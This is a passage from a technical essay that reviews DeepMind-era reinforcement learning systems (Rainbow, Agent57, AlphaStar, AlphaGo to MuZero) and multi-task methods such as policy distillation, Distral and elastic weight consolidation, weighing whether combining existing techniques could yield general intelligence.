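Clark and colleagues ran their ablations on five games chosen to represent the full set. The Impala network had by far the largest effect, raising the score by 142%. The full program scored 7.7 on these games, so this implies about 3.2 without Impala. They also put the Impala network into Rainbow without the other additions, which gave 6.3, and they list the original full Rainbow at about 3.6. These four numbers allow a comparison that Rainbow's own ablations did not:

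| | Older network | Impala network |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Rainbow with the other additions | about 3.2 | 7.7 |

The other additions brought no gain with the older network but added 1.4 with the Impala network. The left-hand column is approximate, because one figure is calculated and the other may come from runs under slightly different rules. Two of the additions, the pooling layer and the parallel games, also lowered the score and were included to save time and computing power. Even so, the pattern fits an interaction, in which the value of one change depends on whether another is present. The combination was successful but lopsided, since the better network alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over Rainbow.

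Measurements on the shooting game Phoenix suggest one reason for the interaction. Clark and colleagues counted how often a single update changes the program's preferred move. In the full program, this happened in 3.8% of situations. Without Munchausen learning it rose to 11%, and without the new distributional method it fell to 0.5%, so the two parts have opposite effects. Removing either one cut the score from about 330,000 to about 185,000. The researchers think the two parts together keep the rate of change low enough not to harm learning but high enough to help the program explore.

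They also found that noisy networks could not completely replace random moves. At the basketball game Double Dunk, the program scored about 0 with noisy networks alone and 23 with both methods. But random moves hurt its performance at Phoenix and Battlezone, where it needed very precise control. They therefore used both methods for the first half of training and then switched off the random moves. The team found this schedule by trial and error, and nothing in the theory of either method predicts it.

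### The same parts in robot control

If each part of Rainbow had a fixed value, the parts would rank the same on other tasks as they did in the Atari ablations. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022) partly tested this on simulated robots in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*. Q-learning is awkward for robots because it needs a value for every possible action. If each of 38 motors can push fully one way, push fully the other way or stay off, there are 3³⁸ combinations, more than a billion billion. Their program estimates values for each motor separately and averages them, so it needs only 114 outputs. It also uses double Q-learning, prioritised replay and multi-step targets, which are three of Rainbow's parts. In further experiments, they also tried distributional learning.

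| Part | 57 Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Large loss when removed | Little final effect on most tasks; helped on the humanoid |
| Multi-step targets | Large loss when removed | Little final effect |
| Distributional learning | Clear loss when removed, but only late in training | Slight gain when added |
| Double Q-learning | Little overall effect | Little final effect on most tasks; helped on the humanoid |
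| Noisy networks | Moderate loss when removed | Not tested |
| Duelling network | Little overall effect | Not tested |

On the robots, the three parts mostly affected how fast the program learned the more complex tasks, and rarely how well it did in the end. Multi-step targets, one of the two most valuable parts on Atari, made little difference to the final results. Double Q-learning, which Rainbow hardly needed, helped on the humanoid, a simulated body with 21 controls that was one of the hardest tasks.

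The comparison is imperfect because Seyde and colleagues used a version of double Q-learning with two sets of value estimates, and their simpler tasks may have been too easy to show a difference. But if how much a part helps changes between video games and simulated robots, we should be cautious about predicting how much it would help in a much broader system. This fairly simple program also performed about as well as more elaborate methods designed for continuous control. Splitting the problem by motor mattered more than the number of added techniques, because the ordinary DQN ran out of memory on the largest robots.

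### Agent57 and the hardest Atari games

By 2019 DeepMind's best programs were far above human level on most Atari games but still failed completely on a few. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built Agent57 to fix those failures, and it was the first program to beat the standard human scores on all 57 games.

The two problems they identified were exploring games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and deciding which early actions deserve credit for a late result. In Skiing, for example, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the only reward comes at the end of the run.

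Agent57 builds on two earlier DeepMind programs. R2D2, a descendant of the DQN, has a network with a memory and learns from many copies of the program playing at once. Never Give Up added to R2D2 a bonus for reaching screens that were new to the program, both within a single game and over all of training. Never Give Up learns 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the novelty bonus and its own discount γ.

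Rewarding the agent for novelty helped it solve some games but made it worse at others. R2D2 got the best possible score at Surround, a game in which each player tries to trap the other, but Never Give Up, which added a novelty bonus, played it no better than at random. Badia and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small grid world where picking up a coin ends the game. A policy for maximizing points should go straight to the coin, while a policy for seeking novelty should avoid it and keep wandering. One network had to represent the values for both policies, and as the novelty bonus grew, the policy for maximizing points stopped working.

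Their first change was to use two networks, one for the points and one for the novelty bonus:

Q(s, a) = Q_points(s, a) + β Q_novelty(s, a)

This brought the score at Surround close to the best possible. Their second change was a controller that chooses one of the 32 policies at the start of each game, favouring those that have recently scored well. The policies' discounts range from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.9 of its value with a discount of 0.9999, but only about 0.00004 with 0.99, so missing a gate early in Skiing then has almost no effect on what the agent learns. Using the higher discount for every game made R2D2 unstable, and the controller avoids this by choosing separately for each game. The third change doubled the length of the sequences used to train the network's memory, from 80 steps to 160.

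| Program | Games above human level | Median score | Score at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, which plans with a learned model | 51 | 2382% | 0.03% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 1360% | 64% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 1936% | 50% |
| R2D2 with the controller | 54 | 2358% | 93% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 1933% | 117% |

Agent57's advantage is in the lowest-scoring games, shown in the last column. Its median is no higher than R2D2's and well below MuZero's. Agent57 is a better example than Rainbow of combination producing breadth, because Rainbow's main result was a higher median.

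On ten of the hardest games, Badia and colleagues found that each change improved the result and that Agent57 needed them all to reach human level on all ten. The changes overlapped here too. The controller helped R2D2 more than it helped a version of Never Give Up that already had two networks, because it can reduce β when the novelty bonus causes trouble, and the two networks already dealt with part of that problem.

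Agent57 passed human level on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play. Much of this training turned out to be avoidable. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor called MEME, which Clark and colleagues say used a larger network and learned more from each frame. The paper reports that MEME scored about 860,000 points at Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 2,800 after a billion and 760,000 after 90 billion. At Alien, though, MEME after a billion frames was still far below Agent57's final score.

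### AlphaStar

AlphaStar combined more varied techniques to play a single, much harder game, StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described the program in *Nature* in 2019.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players through supervised learning, which already made it better than most of them. Reinforcement learning then improved it further, with a penalty for moving too far from human play. The penalty kept it from losing useful strategies it was unlikely to rediscover by chance.

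In StarCraft II, as in rock, paper, scissors, a program trained by ordinary self-play can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs. The main players practised against current and past members of the league, while other programs, called exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses in them. The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players with each of the game's three races.

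The ablations covered one map and one pairing of races. Without any human data, the program was far weaker. Plain self-play produced a strong player, but it was worse at beating its earlier versions, and adding exploiters made the main players stronger. Imitation supplied strategies, reinforcement learning improved them, and the league exposed their weaknesses. Combining parts that do different jobs is closer to what a general system would need than combining six improvements to one algorithm. But this combination required a large amount of human play and a training scheme designed around the problems of competitive games, and the resulting program could play only StarCraft II.

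### Breadth on a fixed list of games

Agent57 offers the best support in this group for the claim that existing techniques are enough for AGI if combined properly. Its designers looked at the games earlier programs had failed at, worked out which abilities those programs lacked, and added a component for each. A supporter of the claim could argue that researchers can keep doing this until no failures are left.

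That method depends on having a list of failures. Atari researchers had 57 games, a score for each and years of earlier results from which to see where programs failed. Nobody has an equivalent list for all the cognitive tasks that people can do. Success on a fixed list can also hide losses in the parts that researchers aren't watching. The Southampton program has nearly four times Rainbow's interquartile mean, but Clark and colleagues report that it scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, where Rainbow had 500, and 1 at Venture, where Rainbow had about 1,500. They blame the lack of a part designed for exploration and suggest borrowing one from Never Give Up. This may well work, but curiosity can ruin a program's performance in games it already plays well, as it did in Surround.

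Like the DQN, the Atari programs learned each game from scratch. Clark and colleagues applied their program to three modern games, including Mario Kart Wii, with few changes beyond a larger picture and fewer parallel copies. It consistently finished first on one of the hardest tracks, while Rainbow stopped improving before it could complete any of the three games. This is good evidence that the algorithm works beyond Atari, but none of the ablations measured transfer between games.

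## Learned networks joined to search: from AlphaGo to MuZero

Rainbow and Agent57 choose each move from their networks' estimates, without looking ahead. This is enough for most Atari games, but not for chess or Go, where one good reply several turns later can ruin a move that looks strong. DeepMind joined learned networks to search for those games. Between 2015 and 2019 it built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each building on the one before. Their designers made these programs broader mostly by removing parts or letting the program learn them, whereas Agent57's designers made it broader by adding parts.

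### Cutting down the search in Go

If a game offers about b legal moves per turn and lasts about d turns, there are about bᵈ ways to play it. For chess this is roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³. For Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, it is roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰. No computer can examine all of these games, but a program can reduce the depth of its search by stopping after a few moves and estimating who is winning, and reduce the breadth by ignoring moves that look pointless.

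Chess programs had long evaluated positions with formulas that experts designed, but researchers generally believed that Go was too complex for this. Go programs instead used rollouts, in which the program plays the game to its end with quick, simple moves for both sides and records who won. The average result of many rollouts is a useful estimate of a position's value. Monte Carlo tree search uses these averages to decide which moves to examine further. Before AlphaGo, it had brought Go programs to a strong amateur level.

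### The parts of AlphaGo

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained networks to reduce both the breadth and the depth of the search. They began with a 13-layer policy network, which learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It was right only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the network.

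The team then improved a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

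The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Correlated data had caused a similar problem for the DQN. The team solved the memorisation problem by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking a single position from each. The error was then almost the same on positions the network had seen (0.226) as on new ones (0.234). One estimate from the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

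### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo's search repeats the same steps many times before each move. It starts from the current position and follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a position it has not yet explored. The policy network gives each legal move in that position a probability. The value network estimates the winner, a rollout plays the game to its end, and the program averages the two results. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, if the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, the position scores 0.6. The program then includes this score in the running average of every move on the path to that position.

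At each position along the path, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.10, and the search has tried it 60 times. Its score is 0.50 + 0.10 × 10/61, or about 0.52. Move B has a Q of 0.45 and a P of 0.30, and the search has tried it 20 times. Its score is 0.45 + 0.30 × 10/21, or about 0.59. The search therefore tries B next, even though A has the higher average. B's bonus shrinks with each visit. If B's average stayed at 0.45 and no third move scored higher, the search would try B 29 times before returning to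 A.

An untried move with a probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of only 0.01, so the search might never explore it. The policy network reduces the breadth of the search in this way, but the search can miss a good move if the network gives it far too low a probability. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because that average may come from a few lucky results.

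### AlphaGo with parts removed

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. An improved version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March.

Silver and colleagues also compared versions that judged positions with the value network alone, with rollouts alone, or with both. The version with only the value network beat every other Go program, but the version with both won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. The team thinks the two methods complement each other because the value network estimates the outcomes of games between strong players that are too slow to use in rollouts, while rollouts give the exact results of games between weaker, faster players.

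The AlphaGo team also tried both policy networks inside the search. The network trained only on human games worked better there than the copy improved by reinforcement learning, although the copy easily beat it without search. The team's explanation is that people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. The value network, however, did better when it learned from the stronger copy's games. So researchers cannot choose the parts of a combination just by picking whichever performs best alone.

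### AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and learning

AlphaGo depended on a large collection of expert games, and few problems have one. When DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, it explained that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The new program starts with random weights and learns only from games against itself. It uses no rollouts, and a single network supplies both the move probabilities and the value.

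The main change in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, was to put the search inside the training, so that the network learned from it. In the original AlphaGo, the search used networks that had already finished learning. In the new method, the program runs 1,600 simulations in every position of a practice game and turns the number of visits to each move into a probability. These probabilities usually favour much better moves than the network's own, because the search has looked ahead. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its value estimates towards the game's final result. The improved network then guides the next search, which gives it better moves to learn from.

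Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the network's estimate of z, π is the search's probability for a move, p is the network's probability for the same move, and the sum is over all moves.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the search gives them 25%, 70% and 5% of its visits. The second part of the loss is then about 1.10, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network's value estimate was 0.2 and the player won, the first part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. One update slightly raises the probability the network gives the second move before any search, and slightly raises its value estimates for similar positions.

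The loop has an outside check, because the rules of Go determine who won each game. The team also added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program might try any move. They used a new version of the network to play the practice games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

The network learns from the search's visit counts for every move, so it can keep several good candidate moves for each position. This probably helps explain why AlphaGo Zero no longer needed human games for variety.

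After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) while its opponent used 48. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network to copy human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It was late to understand ladders, a kind of capturing sequence that beginners learn early.

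### The network with and without search

For the final tests, the team trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million practice games. They rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Each program had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
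| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo with its full search, so its weights now held much of what a search once had to work out. But search still added 2,130 Elo points to its strength in Go, even after the network had learned from millions of searches. Under the Elo formula, that gap means odds of more than 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, although nobody can measure such a wide gap by direct play.

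AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network and the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept rollouts and hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. This shows that a program could reach a higher level without any of these three features, but not which of them made Master weaker, because all three differed at once. Rollouts had clearly helped the first AlphaGo, so their value probably depended on the rest of the system, as the value of Rainbow's parts did.

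Silver and colleagues also tested a residual design, in which signals can skip layers, and a single network that combined the separate policy and value networks. They trained four networks on the same games to cover every combination of old and new. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting expert moves but better at predicting winners. The team attributes part of the gain from combining to speed, but thinks the more important reason is that learning both tasks forced the network to find features useful for both. This is a case of two kinds of learning helping each other in shared weights, though both concerned the same game.

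### AlphaZero and two more games

AlphaZero applied the same loop to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. To do this, Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed features that suited only Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from it, which would be wrong in chess because pawns only move forward. It had also assumed that every game has a winner, while AlphaZero allowed for draws. The team stopped testing each new network against the best earlier one, and used the same search settings for all three games except for the amount of random noise, which depended on the usual number of legal moves.

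Success in chess was uncertain. Convolutional networks suit Go, where a local pattern means much the same anywhere on the board. They suit chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's moves depend on its position. All the strongest chess and shogi programs had also used a different kind of search and knowledge that experts had refined for decades.

AlphaZero nevertheless overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It also won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to far fewer moves.

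The four hours are less impressive than they sound, because 5,000 TPUs produced the practice games, which amounts to over two years of work for one chip. The 2017 tests covered three two-player games of perfect information, meaning games in which both players can see everything that matters. Hassabis describes AlphaZero as having mastered any such game, which goes further than those tests showed. The algorithm would plausibly do well at many others, but the team still had to supply the rules of each game and a way to encode its positions and moves.

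### MuZero and the missing rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to work out what position follows each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers with no fixed meaning.
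- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward it expects.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The search works much as before, except that it uses the dynamics function instead of the rules to predict the result of each imagined move. Suppose MuZero is considering two moves in a row in an Atari game. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0 for the first and 10 for the second, and the prediction function gives the resulting hidden state a value of 50. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, this path is worth 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7.

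To train the three functions, the program takes a stretch of real play and runs the model through the next five moves. At every step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one and the predicted move probabilities with those from the search. It also compares the predicted value with the final result in board games or, in Atari, with the rewards over several more steps plus a search's estimate of the rest. The program adds all these errors into a single loss and adjusts the three functions together to reduce it.

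This loss doesn't require the hidden state to look like a board or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. Many earlier programs with learned models tried to predict whole pictures, and used much of their capacity on details that had no effect on play. MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves. But a model trained this way may lose information that doesn't affect the current goal. If the goal changed from winning at Go to losing, or to making a symmetrical pattern, the model might have to relearn a good deal.

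MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, even though it used a smaller network for each position it examined. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2041% of the human level, compared with 1921% for R2D2, the program from which Agent57 later developed. MuZero had a higher median in a later comparison by Badia and colleagues. It beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games with about half as much play.

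A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searched old games again with the latest network to get better training targets. After 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731%, about three times Rainbow's with the same amount of play. Search was therefore useful for getting more from existing data as well as for choosing moves.

### Where search helped in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how long trained programs searched before each move. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. The team suspects this is because the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which means using only the policy network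 to choose moves.

Search was much more important during training. The team trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning instead of search, using the same network size and amount of training. This version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than the full MuZero and finished far below it. In another test on the same game, a program that ran only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the eight possible moves, still learned well, though programs that ran more simulations learned better.

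These tests covered only one Atari game, so the size of the effect may not be typical. But they suggest that search during training can improve a network even where search adds little to the finished player. Testing only finished players would have made search look nearly useless in Atari.

### More games with fewer parts

| Program | Learns from human games | Uses rollouts | How the search predicts the next position | Games |
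|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Rules | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Rules | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Rules | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | Learned model | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

The method became usable on more kinds of problems as it stopped relying on expert games, rollouts and exact rules. Expert games exist only where people already play well, rollouts need a way to simulate a complete game quickly, and exact rules exist mainly in games and formal subjects. Play in Go also became stronger as these parts were removed.

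MuZero took a different route to breadth from Agent57. It offers some support for the claim that existing techniques are enough for AGI, because it covered a much wider range of games than AlphaGo with the same basic ingredients of deep networks, reinforcement learning and tree search. However, it needed replacements for the parts of AlphaGo it lacked. Self-play replaced human games but required millions of practice games, and a better value network replaced rollouts. A learned model, a newer idea in this form, replaced the rules. Whether that model counts as a new technique is debatable, since earlier researchers had already built models that predicted values instead of pictures.

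### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thinks DeepMind exaggerated how much these programs learned for themselves. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treats intelligence as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways to represent information, built-in knowledge, and experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus replies that people had built in a lot, including the tree search, the convolutional layers, the layout of the board, the rules and, for AlphaGo Zero, the symmetries of Go.

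Silver and colleagues at DeepMind openly list the rules, the scoring system, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge that someone would have to replace for another game. They correctly claim that they gave the program no knowledge of how to play Go well. Marcus makes the broader claim that general machinery such as tree search also counts as something people gave the program. Both claims can be true, but Marcus's way of counting is more useful for judging how far the method might extend.

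Marcus supports his case by comparing these programs with the DQN, which had no built-in rules, board layout or tree search. If the DQN could not have reached the same level at Go, some of AlphaGo's strength must have come from the extra structure. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried the DQN on Go and did not report the failure, but he has no evidence. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment is better evidence for his conclusion, because the researchers kept the network the same and changed how it learned, and the version without search did far worse.

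Marcus also predicted that a system able to handle both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than either AlphaZero or the DQN. MuZero provided a test less than two years later. It has much more built in than the DQN, including tree search and a division into three functions. Compared with AlphaZero, it has a more elaborate algorithm but less knowledge of each game, so Marcus was right about algorithms and mostly wrong about knowledge. He had also thought tree search was of little value for Atari because short-term tactics were enough. That fits the tests of search in finished players, but not the tests of search during training.

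MuZero still relies on some human knowledge. It receives a list of the legal moves in the current position, but has to learn which moves are possible later in the search. It also has to learn what happens at the end of a game, because its search can run past the final move. The researchers chose how to encode each board. They gave the network the last eight positions in Go, but the last 100 in chess so that it could predict draws. Discounts, some of the losses and the number of simulations also differed between board games and Atari. These adjustments are small compared with supplying a complete set of rules, but they required knowledge of the games.

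Marcus's strongest point is that success in one category of tasks is weaker evidence about tasks further from that category. The results with AlphaZero suggest that its machinery may suffice for two-player, turn-based games with no chance or hidden information, where one side's gain is the other's loss. MuZero extended this success to single-player games with frequent rewards and complicated pictures. But its dynamics function predicts only one outcome for each move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for later work. Their method also does not directly address games with hidden cards, such as poker.

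Marcus still supports combining methods, and he praises AlphaGo and its successors as hybrids of deep learning and older symbolic methods, which is roughly what he had been recommending. He thinks general intelligence may need many more built-in parts, and suggests ten, including ways to represent objects, places and causes. His view is compatible with the strong claim that existing techniques are enough, if techniques for all ten already exist. But it conflicts with the hope that a few general techniques can learn everything else from experience.

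### Rewards, practice and separate networks

All four programs had unambiguous rewards. A game of Go has a winner, and Atari shows a score. Success in formal proof is just as clear, which helped the method carry over to AlphaProof. Hassabis considers AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Most human work has no such signal. A manager may not learn for years whether a decision was good, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

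They could also practise a great deal without damaging anything. A person who played ten games of Go every day would need nearly 8,000 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 29 million. MuZero's main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero's search did not use the rules, but it learned chess from games in which other software enforced them, rejecting illegal moves and reporting the result. A robot could use the same algorithm to learn how objects fall, but it would have to drop real ones or practise in a simulator that someone had already built.

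Finally, the researchers trained a new network for each game. *Learning to Play* suggests that the structure of AlphaZero's networks must contain some general element, since the same design learned three games. This is plausible, but it makes AlphaZero a general algorithm, like the DQN, rather than a general system. Marcus doubted that AlphaGo Zero could play on a smaller board without retraining, whereas a person can do so at once. MuZero used a separate set of weights for each of its 60 games, so nothing it learned in one game could help it in another.

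## Many skills put into one network

From 2015 onwards, other researchers at DeepMind tried to put several skills into one set of weights instead of training a new network for each game. A shared network takes less storage and computation, but they mainly hoped that practice at one task would help with another. They often found instead that learning one task interfered with learning another.

### Why shared training can fail

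The simplest method is to train one network on all the tasks at once, but tasks with large rewards can then dominate the training. Suppose a network plays two games, and its value estimates are typically wrong by 100 points in one and by 1 point in the other. With squared error, the first game adds 10,000 to the loss and the second adds 1, so training mostly corrects errors in the first game. The DQN reduced this problem by counting every gain in score as +1, but a game with frequent gains still has larger values than a game with rare ones.

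Training on two tasks can also push the same weight in opposite directions. If one game's errors would raise a weight by 0.3 and another's would lower it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1, which is too little for the first game and harmful for the second. According to *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), such conflicts can make shared training unstable and sometimes make it need more data than separate training.

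A network that learns tasks one after another can lose its old skills. While it learns a second game, the loss doesn't measure how well it still plays the first, so training changes the weights that the first game depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old data with new data prevents it, but Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the system must then store and replay data from every task it has learned.

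### Copying specialist players

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained a separate DQN for each game and then trained one student network to copy them all. Each DQN played its game and recorded the screens and its value for every possible move. The student learned from each game's records in turn. It shared about 90% of its weights across all the games but had a small separate output section for each one, and the researchers told it which game it was playing.

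Copying the values directly works badly, because the best move is often worth only slightly more than the others. The team therefore turned the teacher's values into probabilities and trained the student to match those:

L = Σ p_T ln(p_T / p_S), with p_T = softmax(q_T / τ)

where q_T is the teacher's list of values for the moves, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sum is over all moves and recorded screens. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature τ (tau) controls how strongly it favours the highest number, and the team set it to 0.01.

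If the teacher values two moves at 5.00 and 5.02, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%, so the student learns almost nothing about which is better. A temperature of 0.01 gives 12% and 88%. The probabilities also stay between 0 and 1 in every game, so a game with large scores no longer dominates training. The student is trained to match these probabilities using the KL divergence, a loss that Rainbow also uses. At Breakout, a student trained this way reached 95% of its teacher's score, while one that copied the raw values reached 34%.

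A single DQN trained on Freeway, Pong and Q*bert averaged 83.5% of the scores of three separate DQNs, each trained on one game. A student network distilled from those three DQNs averaged 116.9%. With ten games, joint training did no better than chance on most of them in early trials. A distilled student averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores on the ten games, ranging from 32% at Space Invaders to 155% at Seaquest.

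The single-game results suggest that the figure of 116.9% does not reflect positive transfer. Nearly all of the lead over the teachers comes from Q*bert, where the three-game student scored 150% of its teacher's score, but a student that copied only the Q*bert teacher scored 155%. The three single-game students average 117.4% by the same method, so sharing a network lowered the average only slightly. Rusu and colleagues attribute the improvement over the teachers to distillation itself, which seems to act as a kind of regularisation.

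Sharing one network hurt performance more with ten games. The team also trained ten single-game students, each with a quarter of a DQN's weights. These averaged 108%, better than the ten-game student, and had about 4.3 million weights in total, compared with its 6.8 million.

### A shared policy for related tasks

In Distral, the copying goes in both directions. Each task has its own policy, and a shared policy learns to imitate all of them. The task policies in turn pay a penalty for moving away from the shared one. Leaving out the discount, the policy for task i tries to get the highest expected total of

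R_i − c log(π_i / π₀) − k log π_i

where R_i is the reward, π_i and π₀ are the probabilities that the task's policy and the shared policy give to the chosen action, and c and k are constants. If the task's policy gives an action a probability of 0.8 and the shared policy gives it 0.4, the penalty is c × log 2, or about 0.69c. A habit that is useful in several tasks, such as walking down a corridor to reach another room, can then spread through the shared policy to the rest.

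The last term rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Without it, when one task is much easier than the others, the shared policy can settle on solving that task before the hard ones have produced any reward, and then all the task policies stop exploring.

Teh and colleagues tested Distral on tasks in a first-person 3D environment. It learned faster and finished with better scores than versions of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the same tasks together. It was also less sensitive to its settings. These results are better evidence of transfer than the distilled Atari players provide, but the method assumes that all tasks share the same controls and kind of observations. The finished system also keeps a separate policy for each task, so it doesn't fully merge the skills.

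### Protecting old skills

Policy distillation and Distral both learn from all the tasks during the same period of training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted a network that could learn tasks one after another. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was for task A and then holds the important weights near their old values during task B. The loss is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

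where L_B is the ordinary loss for task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, taken from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in that weight.

Suppose λ is 1 and learning task B would move two weights by 0.5 each. If the first has an importance of 10 and the second 0.1, the penalties are 1.25 and 0.0125. Training will therefore leave the first weight nearly where it was and mostly change the second. This relies on large networks having many sets of weights that solve the same task, so a solution to task B probably exists close to the solution to task A.

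The team first tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed pattern for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier patterns. Protecting all the weights equally preserved the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. It used mostly the same weights for similar patterns, but separate weights in the early layers for very different ones.

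They then trained a DQN on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. Each game added at most 1 point to the total, for play at human level or better, so the maximum was 10. With plain training, the network's total never passed 1. With EWC, it learned several of the games, but its total was still below that of ten separate DQNs, even though the team had chosen only games that a DQN can play at human level. The network also had about four times the usual number of weights, a few weights reserved for each game, a separate store of recent play for each game, and a program that recognised which game was being played.

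One likely cause is that the importance estimates were too confident. When the team added noise only to weights that the estimates marked as irrelevant to Breakout, the score still fell. Loke, Quadri and colleagues later ran a replication on shuffled and rotated digits, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), and found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly slower at learning new tasks. This trade-off is built into the method because protecting a weight makes it less available for new learning. Today's foundation models still have trouble learning continually.

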